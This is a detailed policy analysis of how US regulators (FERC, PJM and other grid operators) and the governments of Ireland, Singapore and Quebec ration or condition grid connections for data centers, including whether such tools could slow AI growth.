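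In March the White House introduced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" the generation their data centers need and to pay its full cost. By August, 38 data center companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. PJM's filing would have added a consequence, because a company that brought no new power would have been among the first to lose its supply.

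Consumer advocates were most interested in the auction. On August 28 the Maryland People's Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers, asked PJM to confirm that it could still adjust the figures for the next auction as it learned more about large loads. PJM (2026) replied by pointing to its proposal to leave out large loads that brought no capacity. Opponents could repeat their 2025 objections, and FERC agreed with the two main ones.

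### What FERC decided

On October 9 FERC rejected both the cuts and the rules for bringing new capacity. It concluded that the cuts would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates and appear to discriminate against large loads", as quoted in T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

PJM had tried to avoid the jurisdiction problem by setting only the number of megawatts each area had to cut and letting states and utilities decide which customers to cut and how to share the costs. It called this "cooperative federalism" and pointed out that FERC had already accepted conditional service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central United States. But PJM based each area's number on a count of particular retail customers, and the purpose was to cut those customers off first. PJM also proposed how to pay them. That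 probably left states too little to decide.

PJM's design had another weakness. Even if FERC had approved the design, each state would still have had to write its own rule for cutting off data centers first. Without one, a utility could have met PJM's order by disconnecting neighborhoods instead.

PJM argued that treating new large loads differently was not discriminatory because they cause the shortage and so form a separate class. Ohio's commission accepted a similar argument when it approved AEP Ohio's tariff. PJM's evidence was strong, since data centers make up 30 of the 32 GW of expected growth, but its cutoff date was a crude way to define the class. A 60 MW factory that opened in July 2027 could have lost power before a 500 MW data center that had opened in May.

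FERC did approve the Large Load Registry, a database of every customer with a load of 50 MW or more at a single site. Utilities have had to report to it since October 12, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. PJM planned to record each site's location, size, opening date, backup generators and fuel, and to share the information with states and utilities under confidentiality rules. The registry does not slow AI growth by itself, but a state that wanted to cut power to data centers first would need this list, because it shows which sites can move to backup power and how much relief that would give the grid.

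One of the commissioners, David Rosner, wanted states to use their authority. He said that in an emergency, data centers that serve no critical function should lose power before ordinary customers, and he asked state regulators for "clear rules for which customers should be curtailed first". He also said these cuts should come only after grid operators have called on everyone who volunteered to cut back. PJM had planned to cut off data centers before calling on those volunteers, so a state that followed Rosner's advice would interrupt data centers less often than PJM's plan would have.

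The backstop purchase also stalled. FERC accepted it on September 29 but suspended it until February 28, 2027, mainly because of a dispute over who should pay. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) explains that PJM wanted to divide the cost among utility areas according to their expected growth. FERC was concerned that PJM's measure could miss data centers already included in its basic forecast, leaving other customers to pay their share. The Department of Energy argued that large loads should pay for the generation they need. PJM promised a revised version by the end of October.

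Within days of the October order, warm weather and plant maintenance left the region's power supplies tight, and the Department of Energy issued an emergency order for October 13 to 16. It let PJM call on backup generators, as a last resort, before declaring the highest level of emergency. A similar order in May had covered data centers with backup power. The federal government can therefore already move data centers off the grid for a few days in a crisis, but only if the energy secretary decides to issue an order.

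### Which states could write the rule

All 13 PJM states and the District of Columbia could now decide who loses power first, at least among customers of the utilities they regulate. A commission could require each utility to file a plan that cuts power to large data centers first, or could approve a tariff that makes their service non-firm. Utilities may already give PJM their plans for reducing load, so those plans and the state rules could be made consistent. A legislature could go further and write the curtailment requirement into law, as Texas did with SB 6.

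No PJM state appears to have set the order in which customers would lose power yet. Virginia, the state with the most data centers, appears to have gone furthest. PJM's August filing mentions workshops on the subject led by the State Corporation Commission, which regulates Virginia's utilities. A commission that tried to set an order would have to justify treating data centers differently, as Ohio's did, and could point to the risk of blackouts.

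States are in a weaker position to make data centers bring new power. In Virginia and West Virginia, the main utilities own power plants, and the state commission can require new generation as a condition of service. In Pennsylvania, Maryland and New Jersey, as in Ohio, the utilities mostly own only wires. Their commissions can tell a utility which customers to disconnect but have little control over whether a data center's supplier builds anything. Maryland tried to get a plant built by guaranteeing its owner a fixed price if the plant sold capacity in PJM's auction. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016) because FERC alone sets wholesale rates.

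### What a state rule could not reach

A state rule would apply only within that state, but PJM balances supply and demand across the whole region. If Virginia's utilities cut 2 GW of data centers during a shortage, the freed power would help prevent outages in Ohio and New Jersey too. Only Virginia would become less attractive to developers, while its neighbors would share the benefit. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and developers can build elsewhere until all the states act.

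States don't control the timing either. PJM decides when an emergency has begun and how much each area must cut. Unless PJM changes its procedures, as Rosner urged, a state's list would mostly matter at the last step, when utilities are already shedding load. Data centers would then lose power in the few hours when utilities had to cut off some customers, which would have little effect on a year's computing.

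Federal law also limits what states can do before a data center connects. In June, FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study transmission service for large loads (Mondaq, *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development*, 2026). A state that tried to slow data centers by changing those studies would probably lose in court. FERC left open other questions about its authority over large loads. PJM has since proposed to study data centers and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

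A state also cannot take data centers out of the forecast that sets the capacity price. PJM had told FERC that removing them depended on the rules for bringing new capacity, which FERC rejected. The next auction, for the year that begins in June 2029, is due this month. *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns* (Monterose, 2026) reported on November 30 that the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel and other watchdogs had asked FERC to stop the auction because they fear that data centers will raise household bills again.

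## The federal orders of June 2026: faster connection in return for flexibility

In June 2026, FERC ordered PJM and the five other grid operators it regulates to connect data centers faster, four months before it stopped PJM from cutting off data centers first. In its June 18 announcement, FERC promised "speed-to-power" and gave "leading the global race on artificial intelligence" as one reason. It also wanted to keep the cost of new lines off other customers' bills.

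Under part of FERC's plan, a data center that agrees to cut its electricity use when the grid is strained could connect before the lines it needs are finished. FERC's other tools include study deadlines, deposits and requirements to prove that a project is real. Regulators could in principle use all of these tools to slow connections instead, although federal law makes that difficult.

### What the Energy Secretary asked for

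On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a power granted by a 1977 law to send FERC a proposal for a new national rule. FERC has to consider the proposal, but it is an independent agency and may decide on something else.

Wright wanted FERC to standardize the procedures and agreements for connecting large loads to transmission lines, as it did for power plants in 2003. He also wanted engineers to study a data center together with any power plant beside it, because the pair may need fewer new lines than either would alone. Mondaq's *Accelerating Grid Access For Large Loads* counts fourteen principles in the request.

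A national rule would have brought FERC into a process that utilities and states had mostly run. The law firm Balch & Bingham (2026) warned that such a rule could draw FERC into matters that the law reserves to states, such as retail service, the siting of facilities and whether a region has enough power plants. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments. In April 2026 it agreed with Wright that reform was urgent, and in June it took a narrower approach, issuing a separate order for each grid operator.

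The method used in the orders let FERC avoid deciding whether it has authority over every large load that connects to a transmission line. Analysts told Bloomberg Law (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026) that it also shields FERC, for now, from lawsuits over its authority.

### Six orders and five issues

Two sections of the Federal Power Act explain how the orders work. Under Section 206, FERC can replace a grid operator's rules, but only after finding that the existing ones are unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. Under Section 205, the grid operator proposes its own change, and FERC must accept it if it is just and reasonable, even if FERC prefers a different design.

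FERC used Section 206 to get proposals under Section 205. In its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC made a preliminary finding that PJM's rules appeared unjust and unreasonable because they lacked clear provisions for large loads. PJM had 60 days to defend its rules or suggest changes, and could ask for a pause of up to 90 days to prepare its own proposal. The orders did not themselves change any rules. But Commissioner David LaCerte wrote that he was "prepared to play jurisdictional hardball, if needed", and that FERC would dictate the solutions if the replies were inadequate.

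FERC raised five issues across the six regions:

1. Applications and studies. Grid operators should accept requests at any time, charge a non-refundable fee and demand stronger proof of readiness at each stage. Studies should take no more than 60 to 90 days.
2. Costs. Operators should publish the grid upgrades that large loads require and what they cost. The utility or supplier serving a data center should guarantee a minimum payment, backed by financial security, even if the site never opens.
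3. Data centers that share a connection with a power plant or generate their own power. Operators should have clear rules and charges for them.
4. Flexible data centers. Those willing to limit their use of the grid should have services designed for them.
5. Power plants built to serve a nearby data center. A plant that limits its output to what the data center needs should get a quicker study.

The 60-to-90-day limit would greatly shorten studies in places where they now take up to two years. It would help less where construction causes most of the delay, so FERC also wants operators to consider equipment that lets existing lines carry more power. Manufacturers say they can install this equipment in one to three years. Commissioner Judy Chang cited devices in San Jose, California, that made room for another 100 MW at a congested substation by redirecting power between lines.

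FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer of 50 MW or more at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. It also wants grid operators to receive hourly forecasts and live data from these sites, and to be able to disconnect them remotely when reliability requires it. The customer would pay for the equipment.

The states still regulate retail sales and power plants, and they still decide who may sell power to a data center and whether and where a company may build one. FERC claimed exclusive authority only over how operators study a large load's effect on the transmission system and what they charge for transmission. It regulates the transmission service that a utility or supplier buys for a data center and, in some states, that the data center buys directly.

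The orders also apply only to the six grid operators and their transmission owners. RMI notes that FERC merely encouraged other utilities, including most of those in the Southeast and much of the West, to make similar changes. Most of Texas is outside FERC's jurisdiction. FERC told operators to protect agreements that data centers had already signed or were about to sign, so the new rules will mainly affect later projects.

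### What the grid operators proposed

All six grid operators replied between November 13 and 19, according to *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). The table is based on Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

| Grid operator | How a large load would connect | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PJM (Mid-Atlantic and Midwest) | One 12-month study of data centers and power plants together; three new services | Flexible customers must cut within five minutes |
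| SPP (central US) | Existing fast study; interruptible service for up to seven years; a new price-based service | The site pays for upgrades above a cap |
| NYISO (New York) | New procedures with firm, non-firm and zero-withdrawal service | Security agreements; public list of upgrades |
| MISO (Midwest and South) | Several related filings, including a price-based service | Standard cost agreements; security tied to upgrades |
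| CAISO (most of California) | Local utilities stay in charge; an interim flexible connection | Cuts in use until upgrades are ready |
| ISO New England | Firm service, or a service that depends on price | New power supply for firm service; exit fee |

PJM's three services let a customer rely less on the grid. Interim service lets a site draw power while its lines are under construction, but that power may be cut. Firm contract demand guarantees power up to a set number of megawatts, and non-firm contract demand provides power up to a set limit that PJM can interrupt. For example, a 500 MW data center that can always cover 300 MW with its own equipment could reserve 200 MW of firm service, and PJM would not need to build lines for the other 300 MW.

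Customers would have to show that they can reduce their use within five minutes of an instruction. Texas gives data centers that share a connection with a power plant 30 minutes. PJM would suspend a customer's service for 120 days after the first failure to follow an instruction and end it after the second.

A site with no other source of power would lose a third of a year's computing in a 120-day suspension. Using the Ohio section's figure of about $830 million a month per idle gigawatt, a 500 MW site would lose about $1.6 billion. Owners will probably install batteries and generators that take over automatically.

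PJM's joint study would take four times as long as the 90 days FERC suggested, although it would cover both the data center and the power plant. PJM would also record how much power each existing large load uses and study any increase above that baseline, so a running data center could not expand without a review. It wants to limit how much on-site generation customers may subtract from their grid use, which would mostly affect sites with private power plants.

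SPP had already adopted much of what FERC wanted. It studies large loads in 90 days, and in June FERC approved SPP's interruptible service, which can last up to seven years. AI chips stay competitive for roughly five years, so a data center could run its first set for that whole period before it needed firm service.

SPP's new price-based service lasts one to ten years and is available only where the grid needs no upgrades. SPP would cut these customers' power to zero whenever the local price rose above $25 per megawatt-hour, or 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. This trigger is about a third of the default energy price used in the Ohio section. The triggers in MISO, New York and New England are much higher.

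An AI company without its own generators would probably not want SPP's price-based service, because each megawatt-hour of lost running time costs it about $1,140. Cryptocurrency miners, whose machines are cheaper, would find the service more useful.

SPP also wants to limit how much its other customers pay for each new connection. They would share upgrade costs up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower, so $25 million is the limit for any site of 50 MW or more. If a 500 MW data center needed $200 million of upgrades, it would cover $175 million, over up to 40 years. That is 0.7% of the roughly $25 billion such a site costs to build and equip, so the cap would protect household bills but do little to discourage AI companies.

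New York would count buildings within two miles of each other as one site if they are also close together on the grid, which would make it harder to avoid the 50 MW threshold by splitting a campus. MISO's reply matters because data center capacity there has grown 43% a year since 2020, the fastest of any region, according to the law firm Day Pitney.

ISO New England's plan could do the most to slow data centers, because customers who want firm service would have to bring new power supply. A site that couldn't find new supply would have to accept interruptions or wait for a new power plant. In October FERC rejected PJM's similar attempt to favor data centers that bring new power. FERC has not ruled on New England's requirement. It may have a better chance of approval because it is a condition of firm transmission service, which FERC regulates.

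### When FERC will decide

Comment periods were still open at the start of December. PJM asked for a 60-day comment period and wants several of its changes to take effect on March 16, 2027, and others later. A filing under Section 205 normally takes effect after 60 days unless FERC rejects or suspends it, or the operator asks for a later date. FERC can suspend a filing for up to five months, as it did with PJM's backstop purchase.

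The first decisions are therefore likely in early 2027, and some could come much later. If FERC finds a reply inadequate, it can go back to its June findings and write the rules itself. That would probably lead to the court fight over its authority that it has avoided so far.

### Why flexible data centers connect sooner

Engineers build the grid for its busiest hours. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW, and existing customers use 900 MW in a heat wave but less than 500 MW in all but 200 hours a year. A 500 MW data center with firm service would need more lines, because total demand could reach 1,400 MW. If it agrees to use less power when the line is full, it can connect right away. Cutting an average of 150 MW during those 200 hours would reduce its electricity use by 30,000 of the 4.38 million megawatt-hours it could use in a year, or 0.7%.

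The benefit of connecting early can be much larger than that. Suppose a company is planning over H years and would have to wait T years for firm service. If it takes flexible service at once and loses a share c of its computing, it gets H × (1 − c) years of computing, compared with H − T if it waits. Flexible service gives more computing when

c < T ÷ H.

Over five years, a company facing a one-year wait would be better off with flexible service unless it lost more than 20% of its computing, or about 1,750 hours a year. For a three-year wait, the limit is 60%. These limits are for permanently flexible service. A temporary flexible connection is worth more, because the cuts end when the lines are ready.

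The best-known estimate of how much flexible load the country could add comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris and colleagues (2025). They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions that together account for about 95% of US peak demand. They added a constant block of new demand to each region and assumed the new customers would cut back whenever total demand exceeded the region's past peak for that season. They then enlarged the block until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy the new customers could have used in a year.

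| Share of yearly energy cut | New load the grid could serve | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Most of these cuts are partial. At a curtailment rate of 0.25%, a site loses the equivalent of 22 hours at full power a year, spread over 85 hours. The 76 GW of new load is more than the 64.4 GW that S&P Global counted for all US data centers at the end of 2025. At 0.5%, PJM had room for the most new load, 18 GW.

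The study shows only that existing power plants and lines are idle much of the time. It describes its results as a first-order estimate and does not model limits on the transmission network. Those limits matter because spare capacity elsewhere in PJM would not help the Ohio sites waiting for a new line around 2031. Flexible service might help some of those sites, but only a study of the local lines could show which ones.

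A second weakness is that the method triggers cuts only when demand is unusually high. Grids can also run short in mild weather, when plants are shut for maintenance, as PJM nearly did in October 2026. The calculation also assumes that a region has enough power to meet its past peak with reserves, but PJM is already short of its target. The real limit is therefore probably lower than 76 GW at the same level of cuts, and data centers would need to cut back at times the study leaves out.

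Flexible data centers would also raise costs for other customers. They would make existing power plants, including some expensive ones, run for many more hours, which would raise wholesale prices even if it never caused a shortage. Chang supported the June orders but warned that the new services would mean running the system "tighter" than before. She asked each region for evidence on how that would affect reliability.

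Companies have begun to test whether AI data centers can reduce their power use without stopping. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) describes a test at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. Software from the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours during a period of high electricity demand. The software slowed or paused jobs that could tolerate delay, such as some training, and kept more urgent jobs within agreed performance limits.

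The Phoenix test was much smaller than the sites now seeking connections. Its 256 chips use at most a few hundred kilowatts, less than a thousandth of what a 500 MW site uses. Emerald AI also sells the software and was among the companies that told FERC flexible data centers could reduce the need for new lines. Evidence from a company running its own machines is somewhat more useful. Google said in August 2025 that it had cut the power used by machine learning during three grid events in Omaha in 2024, and it agreed to do the same for utilities in Indiana and Tennessee.

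Neither case shows that a large AI site could shut down completely within PJM's five minutes, but a site with batteries and generators may not need to. Savalia (2026) argues in the opinion piece *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* that customers who arrive ready to be flexible will get power sooner. The prospect of faster power gives developers a strong reason to buy batteries and generators, which would also protect them against most of the stricter curtailment rules that a regulator might adopt later.

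### Could FERC use the same tools to slow AI?

Each part of FERC's plan could be made stricter, with very different effects.

| Tool | Current proposal | Stricter version | Likely effect on a large AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study deadline | 60 to 90 days (FERC); 12 months (PJM) | No deadline, or fewer studies each year | Large, if the study is what holds up the site |
| Fees and deposits | Higher at each stage | Tens of thousands of dollars per megawatt | Small |
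| Readiness tests | Evidence that the project is real | Proof of a customer, permits and financing | Small; larger for speculative developers |
| Curtailment | During grid strain, or above a set price | More than 1,750 hours a year | Small with backup power; large if the rule also bans backup |
| New supply | Required for firm service in New England | Required for any connection | Large |

Of these tools, a supply requirement is the easiest to justify as protecting the grid, because it would tie data center growth to the growth of power plants. In PJM, supply grew by only 1.3 GW between the last two main auctions, while data centers are expected to add about 5 GW of demand a year. Refusing data centers that brought no new power would therefore cut their growth there by roughly three-quarters, until developers paid for new plants or moved elsewhere.

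Fees and readiness tests would do much less to slow AI growth. As in Ohio and Texas, they would mostly remove speculative projects, which is why FERC wants them.

Under Section 206, FERC would have to find, based on evidence, that the existing rule is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, and that the replacement is not. To justify a long study, it would need to show that engineers need the time. It would also have to explain why it had changed its position since June, when it treated delay as a reason to reform the rules. To justify 1,750 hours of cuts, it would need evidence that data centers strain the grid in a fifth of all hours. The PJM shortage is the best evidence for a supply requirement, but FERC has already rejected two proposals based on it, one from PJM's market monitor and one from PJM itself.

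Under current law, FERC could not base the missing finding on the danger of AI. It wrote in the June order that it has only the authority Congress has given it. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the act's references to the public interest are about plentiful electricity at just and reasonable rates, and do not let the commission pursue the general welfare. FERC could consider a safety argument only as far as it concerned rates or grid reliability.

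A grid operator might find it easier to tighten the rules than FERC would. Under Section 205, the operator doesn't have to prove that its old rules were unlawful, only that the new ones are just and reasonable. An operator worried about blackouts could propose slowing the growth of large loads, and FERC would have to judge the proposal on its merits. The operator would also have to persuade its members, who include utilities that profit from building lines to data centers.

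A future Energy Secretary could use the law Wright used to ask FERC for stricter rules on large loads. FERC would have to consider the request, but it could again choose something narrower. For now the commissioners want the opposite. LaCerte wrote that the country must "move at breakneck pace to win the AI race".

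## Ireland, Singapore and Quebec: governments that ration connections

While FERC was pressing US grid operators to connect data centers faster, three other governments were limiting how many could connect. Singapore paused new data centers in 2019, Ireland in effect stopped new connections around Dublin in 2021, and since 2023 a minister in Quebec has decided which large customers get power. They wanted to protect electricity supplies, land or climate targets, and none set out to slow AI. Ireland and Singapore have since reopened, partly to attract AI investment. Their limits are older than the American ones, so there is more evidence about whether refused data centers are canceled, delayed or built in another country.

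### Ireland: no new connections, but nearly double the electricity

Dublin attracted data centers partly because it had spare capacity on its power lines. In the 1980s Ireland built two 400-kilovolt circuits to the capital from the Moneypoint power station in the west, and the companies that arrived decades later used up that capacity. EirGrid, the state-owned company that runs the transmission system, signed 16 connection agreements with data centers between 2010 and 2021, according to a minister's answer published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2023).

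On November 23, 2021, Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told EirGrid to assess each data center applying for a grid connection on whether its part of the grid had room for it, whether the developer would bring generators or batteries equal to its demand, and whether it would cut its use on request. The government maintained that this "did not constitute a moratorium" (Oireachtas, 2024), but as of February 2023, no new data center had received a connection offer since the criteria came out.

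EirGrid first told the data centre industry that it would sign no connection agreements in the Dublin region until 2028. Business Post's *Eirgrid U-turn on data centres after IDA chief intervenes* reported that EirGrid retreated to a "case-by-case" approach after the head of IDA Ireland, the state's investment agency, intervened. EirGrid still ended talks with dozens of developers later, according to The Irish Times' *EirGrid halts talks with potential data centres over electricity curbs*.

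Even so, data centers used more electricity every year. The table gives metered consumption from the CSO, Ireland's statistics office, and the average draw calculated from it.

| Year | Data center use | Growth | Average draw | Share of Irish electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 GWh | 22% | 345 MW | 11% |
| 2021 (stop begins in November) | 4,012 GWh | 32% | 458 MW | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 GWh | 31% | 602 MW | 18% |
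| 2023 | 6,339 GWh | 20% | 724 MW | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 GWh | 10% | 794 MW | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 GWh | 10% | 875 MW | 23% |

In the four years after the stop, Irish data centers increased their electricity use by 91% and accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in national consumption. Over the five years from 2020, their use rose about 2.5 times, while data center grid power in the United States, which had no such stop, nearly tripled.

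The growth came from contracts that companies already held, which the CRU's criteria did not affect. EirGrid had agreed to supply about 1,800 MW before the criteria took effect, and developers had applied for another 2,000 MW, according to The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development*. Contracted capacity is now 2 GW, and data centers drew less than half of that on average in 2025. Companies fill a site with servers over many years, and EirGrid expects contracted demand alone to bring data centers to 31% of Irish electricity use by 2034.

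The stop probably had some effect on growth by 2025. Data center use grew about 22% a year between 2015 and 2021. At that rate it would have reached roughly 8,800 GWh in 2025, and the actual figure was about 13% lower. This comparison is crude, because growth might have slowed anyway as the market matured, or accelerated once the AI boom began. The larger effect was on projects that would have opened in the late 2020s but never got a contract. Duggan (2025), in *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers*, reported that investment in new Irish sites had largely stopped.

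### What a new Irish data center must bring

On December 12, 2025, the CRU replaced the 2021 criteria with a fuller policy. The CRU said the policy's purpose was to provide "a pathway for data centres to connect". The conditions depend on a site's size in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are roughly equal to megawatts. Sites below 1 MVA are exempt. Those between 1 and 10 MVA must install generators that can cover their full demand. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that sites of 10 MVA or more must add separately metered power plants or batteries, on site or nearby, that sell into the national market. The data center may not start up until this supply is ready. Within six years of energization, every site above the exemption must also match at least 80% of its yearly use with new renewable power generated in Ireland.

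EirGrid's *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026) applies the renewable requirement to a 100 MW site. Such a site uses 876 GWh a year if it runs constantly, and needs about 700 GWh of new renewable power. Supplying that would take a 200 MW wind farm that averages 40% of its maximum output, or a 400 MW solar farm that averages 20%. If the grid could not absorb 7% of the solar output, the developer would need another 30 MW of panels.

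The site also needs firm supply. If EirGrid credited a gas plant with 80% of its rating, the developer would have to build 125 MW of gas capacity. Assuming €1.5 million per megawatt for wind and €1 million for gas, the two would cost about €425 million, or roughly a tenth of the $5 billion cost of a 100 MW AI site, based on the figure in the Ohio section. An AI company could afford this, and could reduce the initial cost by signing a long contract with a wind developer instead of building the farm.

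Ireland's requirement is stricter than the PJM plan that FERC rejected in October 2026, because it doesn't let a large site start without new supply. The CRU could adopt such a rule because it regulates both the grid and retail supply, so no other regulator could claim jurisdiction.

Location is a bigger obstacle than cost. Greater Dublin has nearly all of Ireland's data centers, and EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) classes it as "fully constrained". When a line fails, a surge of current flows toward the fault, and every nearby power plant adds to it. In Dublin the surge can already exceed what the circuit breakers can safely interrupt, so EirGrid can't connect more generators on the affected networks until it builds new 400-kilovolt lines. That rules out the generation a large data center must bring. EirGrid ends the application process for any site it finds to be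 in a constrained area.

EirGrid thinks 50 to 100 MW might fit at each of Galway, Limerick and Cork, or 150 to 300 MW in total. It advises developers to assume that many substations in those areas can't take new connections until the mid-2030s. Developers have told EirGrid they are interested in building another 6 GW, and this capacity would cover at most 5% of that. Ireland has formally reopened to new connections, but a company that wants several hundred megawatts for AI still can't get that much from the grid soon.

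Environmental groups want tougher rules. In April 2026 the High Court let Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth challenge the policy, according to The Irish Times' *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy* (2026). The groups argue that it breaches Ireland's climate law by letting data centers rely heavily on fossil fuels. Meanwhile, EirGrid is taking applications and expects to make offers in about 7.5 to 18 months. The law firm McCann FitzGerald warns in its briefing *Storm in a DCCOPP* that applicants proceed at their own risk because the court's decision could change the rules.

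The newest Irish limit applies to data centers that are already running. On June 6, 2026, a fault at a Dublin substation caused data centers to drop about 480 MW, or 52% of their demand at the time, as elDiarioAR's *Irlanda toma medidas ante el “significativo riesgo” de apagones* reported. Texas adopted its ride-through rules because of the same problem, but its grid is far larger. EirGrid considers about 900 MW of data center demand compatible with its safety limit, and demand had reached about 1,000 MW that month.

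In September the CRU approved a requirement that data centers stay connected through such faults. Mondaq's *Energy Update* (2026) explains that data centers that can't yet do so may get a 24-month exemption, during which EirGrid caps the average monthly demand of the noncompliant equipment. Short peaks may exceed the cap by up to 10%. Unlike the 2021 criteria, this cap can stop a company from filling a site it has already contracted for. The cap ends once the owner installs equipment that meets the requirement, so well-funded companies will probably be free of it within two years.

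### Singapore: a competition for 280 MW

Singapore has little land and generates nearly all its electricity from imported gas. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when existing ones already used several percent of its electricity. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* dates the pause from 2019 to 2022, while Caillavet (2025), in *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres*, calls it a four-year moratorium. The two differ mostly because the government invited applications again in 2022 but awarded no capacity until July 2023.

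Singapore's government now decides how much capacity to release, invites proposals and picks the best. In the first round, four applicants won a total of 80 MW: Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. The second round offered at least 200 MW, according to the Economic Development Board's fact sheet *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025). On August 21, 2026, the government provisionally awarded 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres and Keppel, out of more than 20 applicants, according to The Business Times' *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW*. Together the two rounds released 280 MW in the seven years after the pause began, compared with the 500 MW that the single site in the Virginia example would use.

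Mondaq's *Singapore's Second Data Centre Call For Application* lists the conditions for the second round. At least half of a site's power must come from approved green sources, such as biomethane or low-carbon ammonia. The site's total power use can be at most 1.25 times what its computers use, down from 1.3 in the first round. Its servers must meet a national standard that aims to cut their energy use by at least 30%. Applicants had to describe their planned spending, research and training in Singapore.

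These conditions limit a data centre's power but increase the computing it can do with each megawatt. Lowering the ratio of a site's total power to its computers' power from 1.3 to 1.25 leaves 4% more for computing. If the server standard achieved its 30% saving, the same power would do about 43% more work. New generations of chips have a similar effect, so computing can grow even when the power allocation is fixed.

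The competition also favors AI. Its aims, according to the fact sheet, include strengthening Singapore's position as "a trusted hub for AI", and applicants had to show how they would use AI to run their data centers. Keppel plans to spend more than S$1 billion on what it calls an AI-ready site.

A government that wanted to slow AI could easily tighten Singapore's method. Nobody has a right to the next allocation, so the government would only have to postpone the next round, which it will consider in 18 to 24 months. It could also add any condition it liked to the scoring, which US utility commissions and FERC can't do.

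### Where the refused data centers went

Data center capacity grew quickly in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, while Singapore was rationing. The consultancy DC Byte put Johor's capacity at about 10 MW in 2021 and well over 1 GW by 2024, though the second figure includes projects under construction and in planning. The increase was more than ten times the 80 MW that Singapore allocated over the same years.

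Some of that growth would have happened without Singapore's pause. Land and power are cheaper in Johor, demand for AI rose everywhere after 2022, and Chinese companies have used data centers abroad to get chips that US export rules kept out of China. But the timing and Johor's closeness to Singapore suggest that the pause sent much of the demand across the border. Asterisk's article notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business have also committed billions of dollars across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Its author opposes a US moratorium, and the commitments don't show how much of the money would otherwise have gone to Singapore.

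The evidence from Ireland is weaker. Ronan Kelly, who runs the lobby group Digital Infrastructure Ireland, said the first wave of AI investment went to Spain and the Nordic countries instead, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026). He gave no figure for lost megawatts, and his group wants looser rules. EirGrid warned the government of a possible "mass exodus" of data centers, DatacenterDynamics reported, but consumption figures show no sign of one so far. Dublin still had 1,150 MW in operation in the first half of 2025, second in Europe to London's 1,189 MW, according to KPMG.

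Existing data centers are expensive to abandon, so a freeze on connections mostly pushes new ones elsewhere. Kelly argues that existing ones could also move as they age. Owners generally renew a data center's systems after about ten years, and many of Ireland's 109 sites are more than five years old. An owner that has to buy new equipment anyway may prefer to install it where more power is available.

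AI training is especially easy to move because nobody is waiting for the answer. Companies can also serve users from farther away with little added delay. Light takes about 15 milliseconds to travel through fiber from Dublin to Madrid and back, while a chatbot often takes seconds to finish a reply. Data protection laws, and customers that want their data kept in one country, prevent some computing from moving.

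A developer that loses its place in Dublin may be delayed by two to three years while it develops a site elsewhere, unless it already has one with room to grow. The delay gets longer if nearby places impose limits too. Amsterdam put a moratorium on new data centers in 2019 and Frankfurt restricted them in 2022, according to The Irish Times' *What the world can learn from Ireland’s battle to power data centres* (2026). Johor began vetting applications in 2024 and rejected almost a third of the first ones.

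Developers that wanted to stay in Dublin could also generate their own power. In March 2026 Pure Data Centres Group opened a 110 MW power system there to run a data center without the grid, and a supplier said five more such systems were under construction in the city. The CRU's policy discourages such gas-fired sites but sets no particular conditions for connecting them to the gas network.

Ireland and Singapore are too small for their limits to have much effect on AI worldwide. Ireland's 2 GW of contracted capacity and Singapore's roughly 1.4 GW of existing capacity together equal about 5% of the grid power that US data centers had at the end of 2025.

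### Quebec: a minister's approval and a separate rate for miners

Quebec has cheap hydroelectric power, and its government-owned utility, Hydro-Québec, was once required to supply almost anyone who asked. Since February 2023 it has had to supply new projects of 5 MW or more only if the energy minister authorizes them. The threshold was previously 50 MW. The minister considers whether the grid can serve the project and how it would affect the economy, society and the environment. In November 2023 the government chose 11 industrial projects totaling 956 MW from requests for many times that amount.

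Most US utilities still have a duty to serve, but Quebec's minister can refuse a data center and give the power to a battery factory instead. The minister could slow the growth of AI data centers without a new law by authorizing fewer of them. Refused applicants probably look for power elsewhere, but their moves are hard to trace because many had not started construction.

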